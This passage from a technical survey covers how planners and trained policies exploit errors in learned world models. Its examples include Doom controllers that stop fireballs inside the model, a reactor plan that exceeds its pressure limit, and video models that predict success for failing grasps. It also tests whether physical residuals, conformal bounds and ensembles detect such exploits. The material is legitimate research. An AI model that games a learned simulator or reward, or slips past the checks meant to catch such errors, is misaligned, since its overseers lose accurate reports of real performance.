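A test on randomly drawn plans would find no bias and a root-mean-square error of 1.8, but the plan chosen from 1,000 falls short of its prediction by 12.5. As the search expands, the chosen plan's predicted outcome improves while its actual outcome gets worse.

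The example treats the errors as independent. Similar plans have similar errors in practice, so 1,000 variations on one plan offer far fewer chances for a lucky error. A planner that follows gradients, on the other hand, doesn't depend on lucky draws. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of an action sequence $a$ as its true cost minus the model's optimism $\epsilon(a)$, which gives

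$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{predicted}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon .$$

Each gradient step combines a direction that improves the plan with one that increases the model's error. An error of the same size for every plan has no gradient and does not change which plan looks best, so only differences in error between plans affect the optimization.

Optimizing actions with gradient steps also pushes the model into latent states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are large (*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, 2025).

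### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by rankings instead of by the size of errors. Let $T$ be the true dynamics, $T'$ the model, and $J_T(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $T$, with a reward $k$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^k$. The pair $(T, T')$ is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi) .$$

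In other words, the model prefers a policy that is worse in reality.

The main result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model and reality form an exploitable pair unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the gradients of the two value functions. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If the gradients always point the same way, the two rankings are identical. This last step relies on the value being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

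The result holds even among good policies, meaning those whose return is within any fixed distance of the optimum, and among nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, the paper found no general condition that guarantees a useful model without reversals.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, since the reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount and an optimizer may never reach it. The paper therefore also defines $\varepsilon$-exploitability, which requires both differences to exceed $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. A $\delta$ of 0.01 means that the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability. The pair is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$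 is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

The formula follows from a bound on a single policy's value error, the difference between its value in the model and in reality. This error is at most $h(h-1)\delta / (1 + (h-1)\delta)$. A reversal by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides requires at least one of the two policies to have a value error above $\varepsilon$. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives $H$.

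For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a horizon about nine times as long requires a model 100 times as accurate. The paper's rule of thumb, $h < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives nearly the same values.

The theorem is difficult to apply to a robot. It covers finite sets of states and actions, and $\delta$ is a worst case over every state, which nobody can measure. Total variation also ignores distance. If reality and the model are both deterministic and the model places a cup 1 mm from its true position, $\delta$ is 1, the same as for an error of a kilometer. The formula then allows a horizon of only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps.

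### A model that conserves energy exactly

A model that conserves energy exactly can still rank policies in the wrong order. Fast, the spring model from an earlier section, conserves energy exactly but oscillates 5% too quickly. Suppose a gripper waits at $x = 1$, the end of the swing, and has to close when the mass arrives. One policy closes it after 29.9 seconds and another after 31.4 seconds. Fast predicts that the mass will be at $x = 1.00$ at the earlier time and at 0.02 at the later one. The true positions are 0.05 and 1.00. A planner that uses Fast will choose the policy that misses, even though both rollouts pass an energy check.

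A model that conserves the right energy gives a planner fewer errors to exploit. The planner can't gain speed without a source of energy, but it can still exploit errors in timing, direction, contact and the response to actions.

An energy check also has to use the correct energy. If a model's learned energy corresponds to a mass 10% too small, its rollouts can balance that energy perfectly and still predict that a given amount of motor work lifts the object 11% too high. A check with the true mass would detect this error. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* describes a model that nearly conserved energy but could not follow a change from attraction to repulsion. That model would mislead a planner that could make that change.

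### Fireballs and valves

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, scoring it by the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

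In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved to extinguish it, a trick that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes does not exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that access to the model's hidden state made such tricks easier to find, because the controller could look for ways to manipulate the game engine's memory.

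They could vary the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did no better in the game than a random policy, which survives 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so this result reflects a broken model more than an exploit found by the controller. Higher temperatures made exploits less reliable, but at 1.30 the model was so difficult that the controller learned less.

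In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues studied planners. One task was to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. They trained a network to predict the process, using data from conventional controllers, and optimized the valve settings by gradient descent through the network. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly, the process departed widely from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

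They also compared planners on simulated robots after five episodes of training. For a cart balancing a pole, which has a single motor, predicted and actual rewards agreed. For Half-cheetah, a running figure with six motors, the predicted rewards rose far above the actual ones, especially with the gradient-based optimizer Adam. The cross-entropy method showed the same effect in a milder form. With better-trained models and constant replanning, it achieved an average return of about 11,000, while Adam drove the simulator into unstable states. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, found over-optimistic predictions for Half-cheetah again, this time with the cross-entropy method. (The energy in that title is a score for unfamiliar transitions, not a physical quantity.)

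### When longer planning makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in recent latent world models by executing the planner's current plan after every round of the search. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 action sequences per round. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

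Among 50 candidate plans from round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. Among 50 from round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on model error.

Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of problems for which the planner finds a successful plan in some round but its final plan fails. The rate ranged from 0% to 68% across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. It was 14% or higher in seven combinations and 8% or lower in the other six, so harmful exploitation is common but far from universal. Comparing three times as many plans per round did not reduce success on the Wall task, which suggests that repeatedly refining plans toward the best-scoring ones does more harm there than comparing more plans.

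The predicted rollouts were of little use for detecting plans that would fail. On Wall, the predicted cost separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.51, almost the same as guessing. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47, because the planner had optimized both successful and failed plans to end in a realistic-looking goal state.

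On Wall, the cause was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal throughout. The planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%.

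Optimization can exploit a model's errors even without a long rollout. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searched near recorded actions for alternatives that the model predicted would come closer to the recorded next state than the recorded action itself. When executed in the simulator, these alternatives missed that state on average, and they missed by more when the search could move further from the recorded action.

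There is also evidence that stronger optimizers do not always exploit an imperfect model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based and sampling-based planners on a simulated navigation task and found that their overestimation of returns grew with the horizon but hardly depended on the planner. The planners overestimated their returns by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. The paper attributes this optimism to a value function that it had deliberately fitted to the higher returns in the data.

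### Policies trained in imagined video

Training a policy repeats the search over thousands of updates, and the policy's behavior can move steadily away from the data that trained the model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one case, the video model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot fails to pick up the object, so training on such a rollout rewards the failed movement.

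Results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, show the effect on performance. The starting policy, which had seen one demonstration per task, succeeded in 40.5% of trials. WMPO, an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator, raised this to 50.9%, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. WoVR starts some rollouts near critical moments and retrains the model once on data from the improved policy. It reached 69.5% overall and 35.8% on the longest tasks. Conventional reinforcement learning with the same number of trials in LIBERO itself reached only 44.6%.

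An exploitable model can therefore still be very useful, although exploitation reduced the benefit of imagined training. Both methods also improved policies on a physical Franka arm, where average success rose from 51% to 64% with WMPO and to 80% with WoVR. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the reward for rollouts that looked unreliable and achieved 63.7% success on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never retrained its model.

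The reward can be wrong even when the video is physically correct. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains a classifier to decide whether a video shows success. On held-out videos from the true simulator, the classifier estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the actual rate was 55.2%. It correctly labeled 268 of the 276 successes, which implies that it also labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes. The motion in these videos was correct, so no physical check could have found the errors. A policy that learned to produce failures of this kind would receive full reward for them.

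### Predicting success for actions that should fail

Video models tend to overestimate success even before anyone optimizes against them. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed a world model 240 action sequences from four robot policies and compared the outcomes in the generated videos with those in a simulator. Some grasps that failed in the simulator succeeded in the baseline model's videos. A line fitted to the baseline's results predicts a success rate in the videos of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds in the simulator, and close to 100% for one that always does. The overestimate is therefore largest for bad policies, and a policy is usually bad when it starts learning.

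*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this tendency directly. It takes an action sequence that succeeds and changes it so that it should fail, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or overshooting the object. Models that accept only text get a written description of the same fault. Failure preservation is the percentage of cases in which the generated video shows the failure. The benchmark also scores whether objects stay consistent, whether motion follows a few rules such as uniform acceleration in free fall, and whether tasks are completed under normal actions.

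| Model | Object consistency | Rules of motion | Task completion | Failure preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 85.7 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Happy Horse | 92.0 | 12.7 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Wan2.1 14B | 51.7 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| DreamDojo 2B | 21.3 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | 43.3 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | 53.0 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 12.8 |

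A world model's physical scores are weak evidence of how optimistic it is. Across the benchmark's 12 configurations, the rank correlation with failure preservation is about 0.4 for object consistency and −0.2 for the rules of motion. With so few configurations, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Comparing the two smaller DreamDojo models suggests one cause. DreamDojo-GR1 received additional training on recordings of a particular robot, which raised its task completion from 14% to 92% and improved its physics scores, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues point out that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn that tasks end well regardless of the action taken.

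A model can score high on failure preservation without modeling the effects of actions correctly if it often shows tasks failing regardless of the actions. This may account for some of Wan2.1's preserved failures, since it completed only 58% of tasks under normal actions. Judging by the percentages, each model probably had only about 39 test cases, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 16 points either way.

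### Which exploits break a checkable law

The exploits differ in whether the imagined trajectory violates a law or constraint, or describes something possible that would not happen after these actions.

| Exploit | Violation in the rollout? |
| --- | --- |
| Fireballs vanish in flight (*World Models*) | Yes, of object permanence |
| Monsters never fire (*World Models*) | No, monsters are free not to fire |
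| Reactor valves and Half-cheetah (Boney and colleagues) | Unknown, since the study reports no mass or energy balance |
| Oversized actions on Wall (Tian and colleagues) | Yes, of the relation between action and displacement; the paper does not report whether imagined paths cross the wall |
| Subgoals in a maze (Liu and colleagues) | Yes for the few that lie inside walls, otherwise no |
| Imagined grasps that fail in reality (Jiang and colleagues) | Only if the object moves without contact or passes through the gripper |
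| Success after a weak grip (Yang and colleagues) | Usually no, unless the grip force, friction and weight are known |

A predicted successful grasp is a normal event in itself, and is wrong only because the grip is too weak to hold the object. To detect this error, a check needs the predicted motion, the action, and the forces the action can produce, and video alone rarely provides the last two. An early release is easier to test, because an object that stays in the air after the gripper opens violates the simple rule that objects need support.

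None of these studies demonstrated an exploit that gained energy from nothing, but they did not calculate energy, so we can't conclude that such exploits are rare. The danger is plausible enough that *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) adds an energy residual to its model's training loss to prevent it. Teleportation is equally hard to rule out. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but the executed path never passes through the door. The imagined path may have gone through either the door or the wall.

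### Residuals before and after optimization

No published study appears to have compared energy or momentum residuals on optimized and unoptimized rollouts of the same model. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze.

From 300 saved states, they executed eight action sequences from each of three sources and compared the predicted with the actual distance to the current subgoal, measured as a squared distance in latent space. The model underestimated this distance by an average of 1.9 for actions recorded in the training data, 1.2 for sequences from a generator trained on that data, and 17.4 for sequences optimized by up to 90 steps of gradient search. Its ranking of the optimized sequences had almost no correlation with their real ranking (−0.03, compared with 0.41 for recorded actions).

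This measures prediction error rather than physical violations, but Liu and colleagues also decoded the maze positions of the planner's higher-level subgoals and counted those inside walls. With gradient search, 2.31% of subgoals were inside a wall, compared with 0.31% when the planner only chose among generated proposals. Optimization thus made this violation of non-penetration about seven times as common, but nearly 98% of the optimized subgoals would still pass the check.

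The comparison is imperfect, partly because choosing the best of many proposals is itself a mild form of optimization. The decoder was also trained on real observations, so it may be less accurate for the unusual latent states that gradient search produces. Finally, each subgoal is a single point, so the count misses imagined paths that cross a wall between two permitted positions.

On tasks whose outcome varied between runs, 2.34% of subgoals in failed runs were inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. Wall violations could matter even at these low rates, because one impossible subgoal can ruin a run that contains many subgoals.

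The missing experiment on energy could use an existing measure, the energy-balance residual. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculated it for 10,000 imagined 16-step trajectories to compare a Lagrangian network with an ordinary one, but did not separate optimized from unoptimized actions. Calculating the residual for recorded, random and optimized actions from the same starting states would show whether it grows with the prediction error. If the residual stayed flat while the error grew, the optimizer would be finding errors that the energy balance cannot detect.

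## Whether physical residuals predict where a model is wrong

A physical residual can be computed without observing the true outcome, so it could serve as a running estimate of how far to trust a rollout. A residual above the noise floor shows that the rollout contains some error, but a small error can produce a large residual, and an error that doesn't violate the law being checked produces none. How well residuals track errors therefore depends on the kinds of error a model tends to make.

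The most direct measurements come from neural solvers of partial differential equations, which describe how a field such as temperature or pressure varies in space and time. The equation being solved is known exactly, so its residual can be computed at every point of a prediction.

### Residuals of a known equation

In Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, one of the test problems is a wave on a surface. If $\hat{u}$ is the predicted height and $c$ the wave speed, the residual at each point is

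$$R = \frac{\partial^2 \hat{u}}{\partial t^2} - c^2 \left( \frac{\partial^2 \hat{u}}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \hat{u}}{\partial y^2} \right),$$

with derivatives estimated from the differences between neighboring grid points and time steps. The true solution has a residual of zero, apart from the error of that estimate.

The size of $R$ is a poor guide to the size of the error, because derivatives magnify fine detail. If $c = 1$ and the prediction contains a spurious stationary ripple $a \sin(kx)$, the error is at most $a$, but the residual reaches $k^2 a$. A broad ripple with $a = 0.01$ and $k = 1$ gives a residual of 0.01, while a fine one with $a = 0.001$ and $k = 10$ gives 0.1, which is ten times the residual for a tenth of the error. A flat surface also satisfies the wave equation, so a network that predicted one at every step would have zero residual unless the check included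 the jump from the initial state.

Conformal prediction turns a score such as $|R|$ into a threshold with a known failure rate. It computes the score on $n$ calibration cases, sorts the results in ascending order, and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. For any model, if a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the threshold with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and a new score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores.

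The usual score is the distance between prediction and truth, which requires true solutions for calibration and gives an interval around each new prediction. Gopakumar and colleagues use $|R|$ instead, so they need only the network's own predictions, but the guarantee then covers only the residual. At least 90% of new predictions will have a residual below the threshold, but this does not limit how far the predicted field is from the true one. They acknowledge this, and note that converting the bound into one on the field itself would require difficult or computationally intensive calculations.

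A bad network satisfies the guarantee as easily as a good one, because its large residuals raise its own threshold. One version of the method rejects a whole prediction if its residual exceeds the threshold anywhere. For $\alpha = 0.1$, it rejects about 10% of predictions, however good the network is. The threshold itself is more informative. Gopakumar and colleagues suggest comparing it with the residual of a conventional numerical simulation, which serves the same purpose as the noise floor of an energy check.

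### Wider intervals where the residual is large

Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses the residual to adjust intervals for the field itself. For an input $x$, a prediction $f(x)$ and a true value $y$, the score is

$$s = \frac{|y - f(x)|}{1 + \lambda |R(x)|} .$$

Calibration on 200 true solutions gives a threshold $\hat{q}$, and the interval for a new prediction is $f(x) \pm \hat{q}\,(1 + \lambda |R(x)|)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the residual $R(x)$ widens the interval. The guarantee now covers the true value, but only on average over all cases. The intervals can be wider where the error is larger only if the residual correlates with the error.

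| Problem | Correlation of residual with error | Variation in interval width ($\lambda = 1$) | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow through porous ground (Darcy) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 90.1% |
| Swirling fluid (Navier–Stokes) | Positive | 0.49 | 90.3% |
| Bending beam | About zero | 0.001 | 90.9% |
| Heat conduction | Negative | 1.06 | 91.2% |

The variation is the standard deviation of the interval width divided by its mean. Width varied most for heat conduction, where the residual tended to be large where the error was small. Coverage was still on target because it measures only how many true values lie inside their intervals, not whether the intervals are wide where the error is large.

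Even the positive correlation on Darcy flow, 0.28, is weak, with the residual accounting for about 8% of the variance in the error. If the residual located errors well, widening the intervals where it is large could let them shrink by more elsewhere. The average interval was 4% wider than an ordinary conformal interval at $\lambda = 1$ and 31% wider at $\lambda = 5$. The magnification of fine detail may partly explain why the residual locates errors poorly. Another reason is that errors spread. In a heat problem, a faulty region changes the temperature around it, so the error can be large where the equation holds perfectly.

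### Calibration cases and optimized plans

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. A rollout breaks this condition even without an optimizer, because the model takes its own predictions as inputs, whereas the calibration inputs are usually true states.

Chin measured the effect in a chain where one network predicts the temperature in a solid and the next uses it to predict how the solid deforms. The intervals for the deformation covered 84.9% of true values when the second network received true temperatures, but only 26.7% when it received predicted ones. In an earlier test, adding random noise of the same size as the prediction errors reduced coverage by only 5.7 percentage points. Real errors do more damage than independent noise because they are correlated across neighboring points. Chin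 withdrew an earlier theorem that claimed to bound the loss of coverage using only the distribution of inputs.

An optimizer breaks exchangeability by choosing plans based on their predicted results. In the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar plans, an interval of ±2.1 around the predicted return contains the actual return for 90% of randomly drawn plans. It almost never does for the plan with the highest predicted return among 1,000, whose actual return is on average 12.5 lower than predicted.

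If the errors the optimizer finds break the law being checked, more than 10% of the chosen rollouts exceed the residual threshold, which is a useful warning. Otherwise, the chosen rollouts pass at the usual rate even though their errors are larger than before.

One can recalibrate the threshold on the plans that the optimizer chooses, but the result is valid only until the policy changes again. When the score is a residual, recalibration requires no real trials. But if optimization has raised all the residuals, recalibration raises the threshold too, and the check no longer flags the increase.

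### Mass and friction implied by imagined pushes

The score in *IMPLY* is the residual left after fitting a single object's properties to several imagined pushes. In the simulated test scene, a puck strikes a box at a known speed $v$, and the box slides a distance $d$ across a table. A heavy box on a smooth table can slide as far as a light box on a rough one, so a single push is compatible with many combinations of mass $m$ and friction $\mu$. Several pushes at different speeds narrow these down.

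The method first runs 9,975 simulations over a grid of speeds, masses and frictions, and interpolates between them to get a function $f(v, m, \mu)$ for the logarithm of the sliding distance. The world model then imagines pushes at $K = 5$ speeds. A grid search finds the mass and friction that minimize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( f(v_k, m, \mu) - \log \hat{d}_k \right)^2 ,$$

where $\hat{d}_k$ is the imagined distance. The root mean square of the remaining mismatches is the self-disagreement. It is a measure of self-consistency, because it compares the model's outputs only with one another. The anchored disagreement adds two real pushes of the same box to the sum:

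$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \left( f(v^{c}_j, m, \mu) - \log d^{c}_j \right)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( f(v_k, m, \mu) - \log \hat{d}_k \right)^2 .$$

The fitted object now has to explain what the real box did as well as what the model imagines.

The first test used 200 boxes and artificial models with known faults. The AUROC measures how well each faulty model can be told apart from one with the true physics.

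| Artificial model | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement | Error in log distance | AUROC, self | AUROC, anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0 | – | – |
| Mass and friction change between rollouts | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Typical slide, whatever the box | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Box never moves | 4.715 | 4.114 | 6.516 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

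An error of 0.368 means the distance is off by a factor of about 1.4. The model that ignores the box makes errors as large as those of the model whose box keeps changing, but a single typical box fits all of its rollouts. Self-disagreement has an AUROC of 0.70 for the model that ignores the box, but this reflects a difference of only 0.001, so it is already close to useless in practice. Reading distances from generated frames adds noise, and even 3% noise raises the score of the true physics to 0.021.

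Noise also weakens the anchored score, but more slowly. The score's AUROC for separating the model that ignores the box from the true physics was 0.98 at 3% noise, 0.90 at 10% and 0.78 at 20%.

The second test used V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent world model that predicts the effect of robot actions on a video scene. *IMPLY* kept the model's encoder fixed and retrained its predictor on 1,500 simulated episodes, with the puck's speed as the action. For each of 300 new boxes, the model received the first frames of the push it had to predict. Sometimes it also received frames from two earlier pushes of either the same box or a different one.

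| Earlier pushes shown to the model | Correlation of predicted with true slides | Error in log distance | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same box | 0.91 | 0.337 | 0.159 | 0.195 |
| Different box | 0.05 | 0.597 | 0.153 | 0.299 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.136 | 0.472 | 0.612 |

When given pushes of a different box, the model simulated the wrong object as consistently as it had simulated the right one. Self-disagreement was lower for the right box in only 52% of cases, compared with 73% for anchored disagreement. Across boxes, anchored disagreement correlated with the error at 0.92 when the model was given the right box and 0.99 when it was given a wrong one, compared with 0.33 and 0.12 for self-disagreement. A second training run gave similar results.

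These correlations are much higher than Chin's, but the anchored score also uses much more information. Two real pushes and an accurate simulator should nearly determine how the box slides at any other speed, so the score comes close to measuring the error directly. Anyone with both could also fit the simulator to the two pushes and predict the slides without the world model. *IMPLY* doesn't report how accurate those predictions would be.

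The score also helped to choose among the three sets of rollouts for each box. The sets it chose had an average error of 0.306, compared with 0.303 for the best possible choice and 0.463 for sets chosen by self-disagreement. Always using the set where the model was shown earlier pushes of the right box would have given about 0.337, so most of the benefit comes from showing the model the right box.

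The method requires a known simulator and a robot that can push the object twice before planning. *IMPLY* tests one type of contact, and its score uses only the sliding distance, so it would miss errors in the box's path or rotation if the distance were right. The evidence comes from a single learned model. An attempt to add Cosmos-Predict2-2B failed because its generated box slid 26 mm at every speed, while the true distances ranged from 26 to 159 mm.

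### Data coverage as a rival explanation

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue instead that world models fail mainly where they had too little training data, and call such failures "inherently a data coverage issue". If so, a good warning signal should detect unfamiliar situations and needs no physics. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control and video games, and trained a Dreamer 4-type world model on 200 of the tasks.

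Their three signals all come from the model itself. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how much the latent state changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of removing noise. The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the spread of the results. Each signal is divided by the average amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three.

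On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. The signals also identified tasks in which the model ignored actions (AUROC 0.87 to 0.89) and tasks in which its rollouts were no better than repeating the last real frame (AUROC 0.92 to 0.94).

Part of this success comes from how Hansen and Wang measure error. They score a rollout by its improvement over repeating the last frame. In a nearly still scene, repetition is almost perfect, so the model can hardly improve on it. The signals are divided by the amount of motion, so they are also large in still scenes. Signal and error would therefore be correlated even if the model predicted still and busy scenes equally well. The amount of motion alone reached an AUROC of 0.93 for the second kind of failure, about the same as the three signals. For ignored actions it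 reached only 0.80, so the signals add some information there.

The evidence that coverage is the cause is also mixed. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted failure, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. The distance to the nearest training examples did better, at 0.73 to 0.81, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than its amount.

Changing the data did help. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels after longer training with all tasks sampled equally, although Hansen and Wang compared the result with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. On ten new tasks, a planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the model had any data from those tasks. After the model was trained on 50 trajectories per task, selected as likely failures using the first signal, the planner scored 0.325. Random actions scored 0.228, and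 expert or human behavior scored 0.362. These scores average only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

Poor coverage and broken physics can both explain the same failure. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, the ball in Pong teleports back into play. Lack of data may be the cause, but a test of the ball's displacement could still detect the jump. Hansen and Wang did not test any physical signal, so their study can't show that one would have been worse. Coverage also can't explain failures in which the observations lack the necessary information, such as the density of the blocks in an undisturbed tower.

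### Detecting states that cannot follow

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to recognize plausible next states. They add noise to the latent vector of the second state in a real transition, then train the network to estimate which way and how far to move the noisy vector back, given the first state. When the network later receives a world model's prediction, a long correction suggests that the predicted state could not have followed the previous one. Training needs only recorded transitions, not predictions labeled right or wrong.

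Alrasheed and colleagues tested it on a latent world model in two navigation tasks, counting the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. Its AUROC was 0.80 in a scene with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. A signal that checked whether the action could be inferred from the predicted transition scored 0.49 in the wall scene, no better than chance. They explain that the world model receives the action as input, so even its wrong predictions tend to agree with that action.

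The method misses predictions that are wrong but reachable, for example when the agent appears in an ordinary part of the maze where this action would not have taken it. Alrasheed and colleagues describe such errors as lying along the set of valid states. An energy check has a similar limitation, because a spring model's error can lie along its energy level set. Moving predictions by the estimated correction reduced the latent error by 6.4% in the wall scene and 3.0% in the maze, and Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the limited gain to errors along the set of valid states.

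The two blind spots differ physically, however. An energy check accepts a pendulum in an unfamiliar position if its energy is right, whereas *MEND* may reject it because the position is unfamiliar. But if the recorded transitions contain an error that violates a physical law, *MEND* learns that error as normal.

### Ensemble disagreement under exploitation

Ensemble disagreement is the most established of these alternatives. Liu, Peng and colleagues use it in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* to discard imagined DreamerV3 rollouts in which too many states have unusually high disagreement for their step. The threshold follows a running average over recent rollouts, so it rises if disagreement gradually rises in all of them.

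In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether ensemble disagreement still tracks errors after a policy has exploited the model. They trained ensembles on recorded data from Half-cheetah and from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They then trained policies in these models without any penalty for uncertainty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. For each imagined state, they set the true simulator to that state, applied the same action, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

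The best measure, the ensemble standard deviation, combines the spread of the predictions with each model's estimate of noise. On recorded data from unfamiliar policies, its rank correlation with the squared error was 0.82 for Half-cheetah and 0.79 for Hopper. On the exploitative rollouts, it was 0.61 and 0.79. The largest difference between any two models' predictions, a purer measure of disagreement, gave 0.58 and 0.75 on these rollouts. Exploitation therefore weakened the signal for Half-cheetah but not for Hopper, and the signal remained informative for both.

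For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds, so most alarms would be false. The result is still far better than the 0.01 expected from random guessing.

Lu and colleagues also found that disagreement detected large errors better than it detected distance from the training data. The AUROC for detecting the top 10% was 0.90 for errors and 0.79 for distance. The models' predictions could agree and be accurate even for states far from the training data. This counts against using distance as a substitute for error. A filter that rejected every distant state would also discard accurate predictions that a policy could learn from.

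Their replay measures the error of one step from an imagined state, which is the error that an energy-balance residual bounds from below. One could therefore compare the residual fairly with disagreement on the same transitions, by testing whether the residual still predicts the error among transitions with similar disagreement. In simulation, the masses and motor torques are available, but foot contacts and joint damping would make the dissipation harder to calculate.

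### Errors that all the models share

Let $f_i$ be the prediction of model $i$ in an ensemble of $N$, $\bar{f}$ their average and $s$ the true state. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_i - s\|^2 = \|\bar{f} - s\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_i - \bar{f}\|^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error of the models. The last term is their disagreement, which can be calculated from their predictions alone. The middle term is the error of the average prediction. It includes every error that the models share, and it can't be determined from their disagreement.

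Models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually have the same training data, architecture and loss. If the data come from a simulator that adds energy, as explicit Euler does on a spring, every model can learn the same gain. The models' predictions then agree closely, but a check of the true energy detects the error. Similarly, every model in an ensemble trained on the faulty Wall data could learn the same conflicting step lengths.

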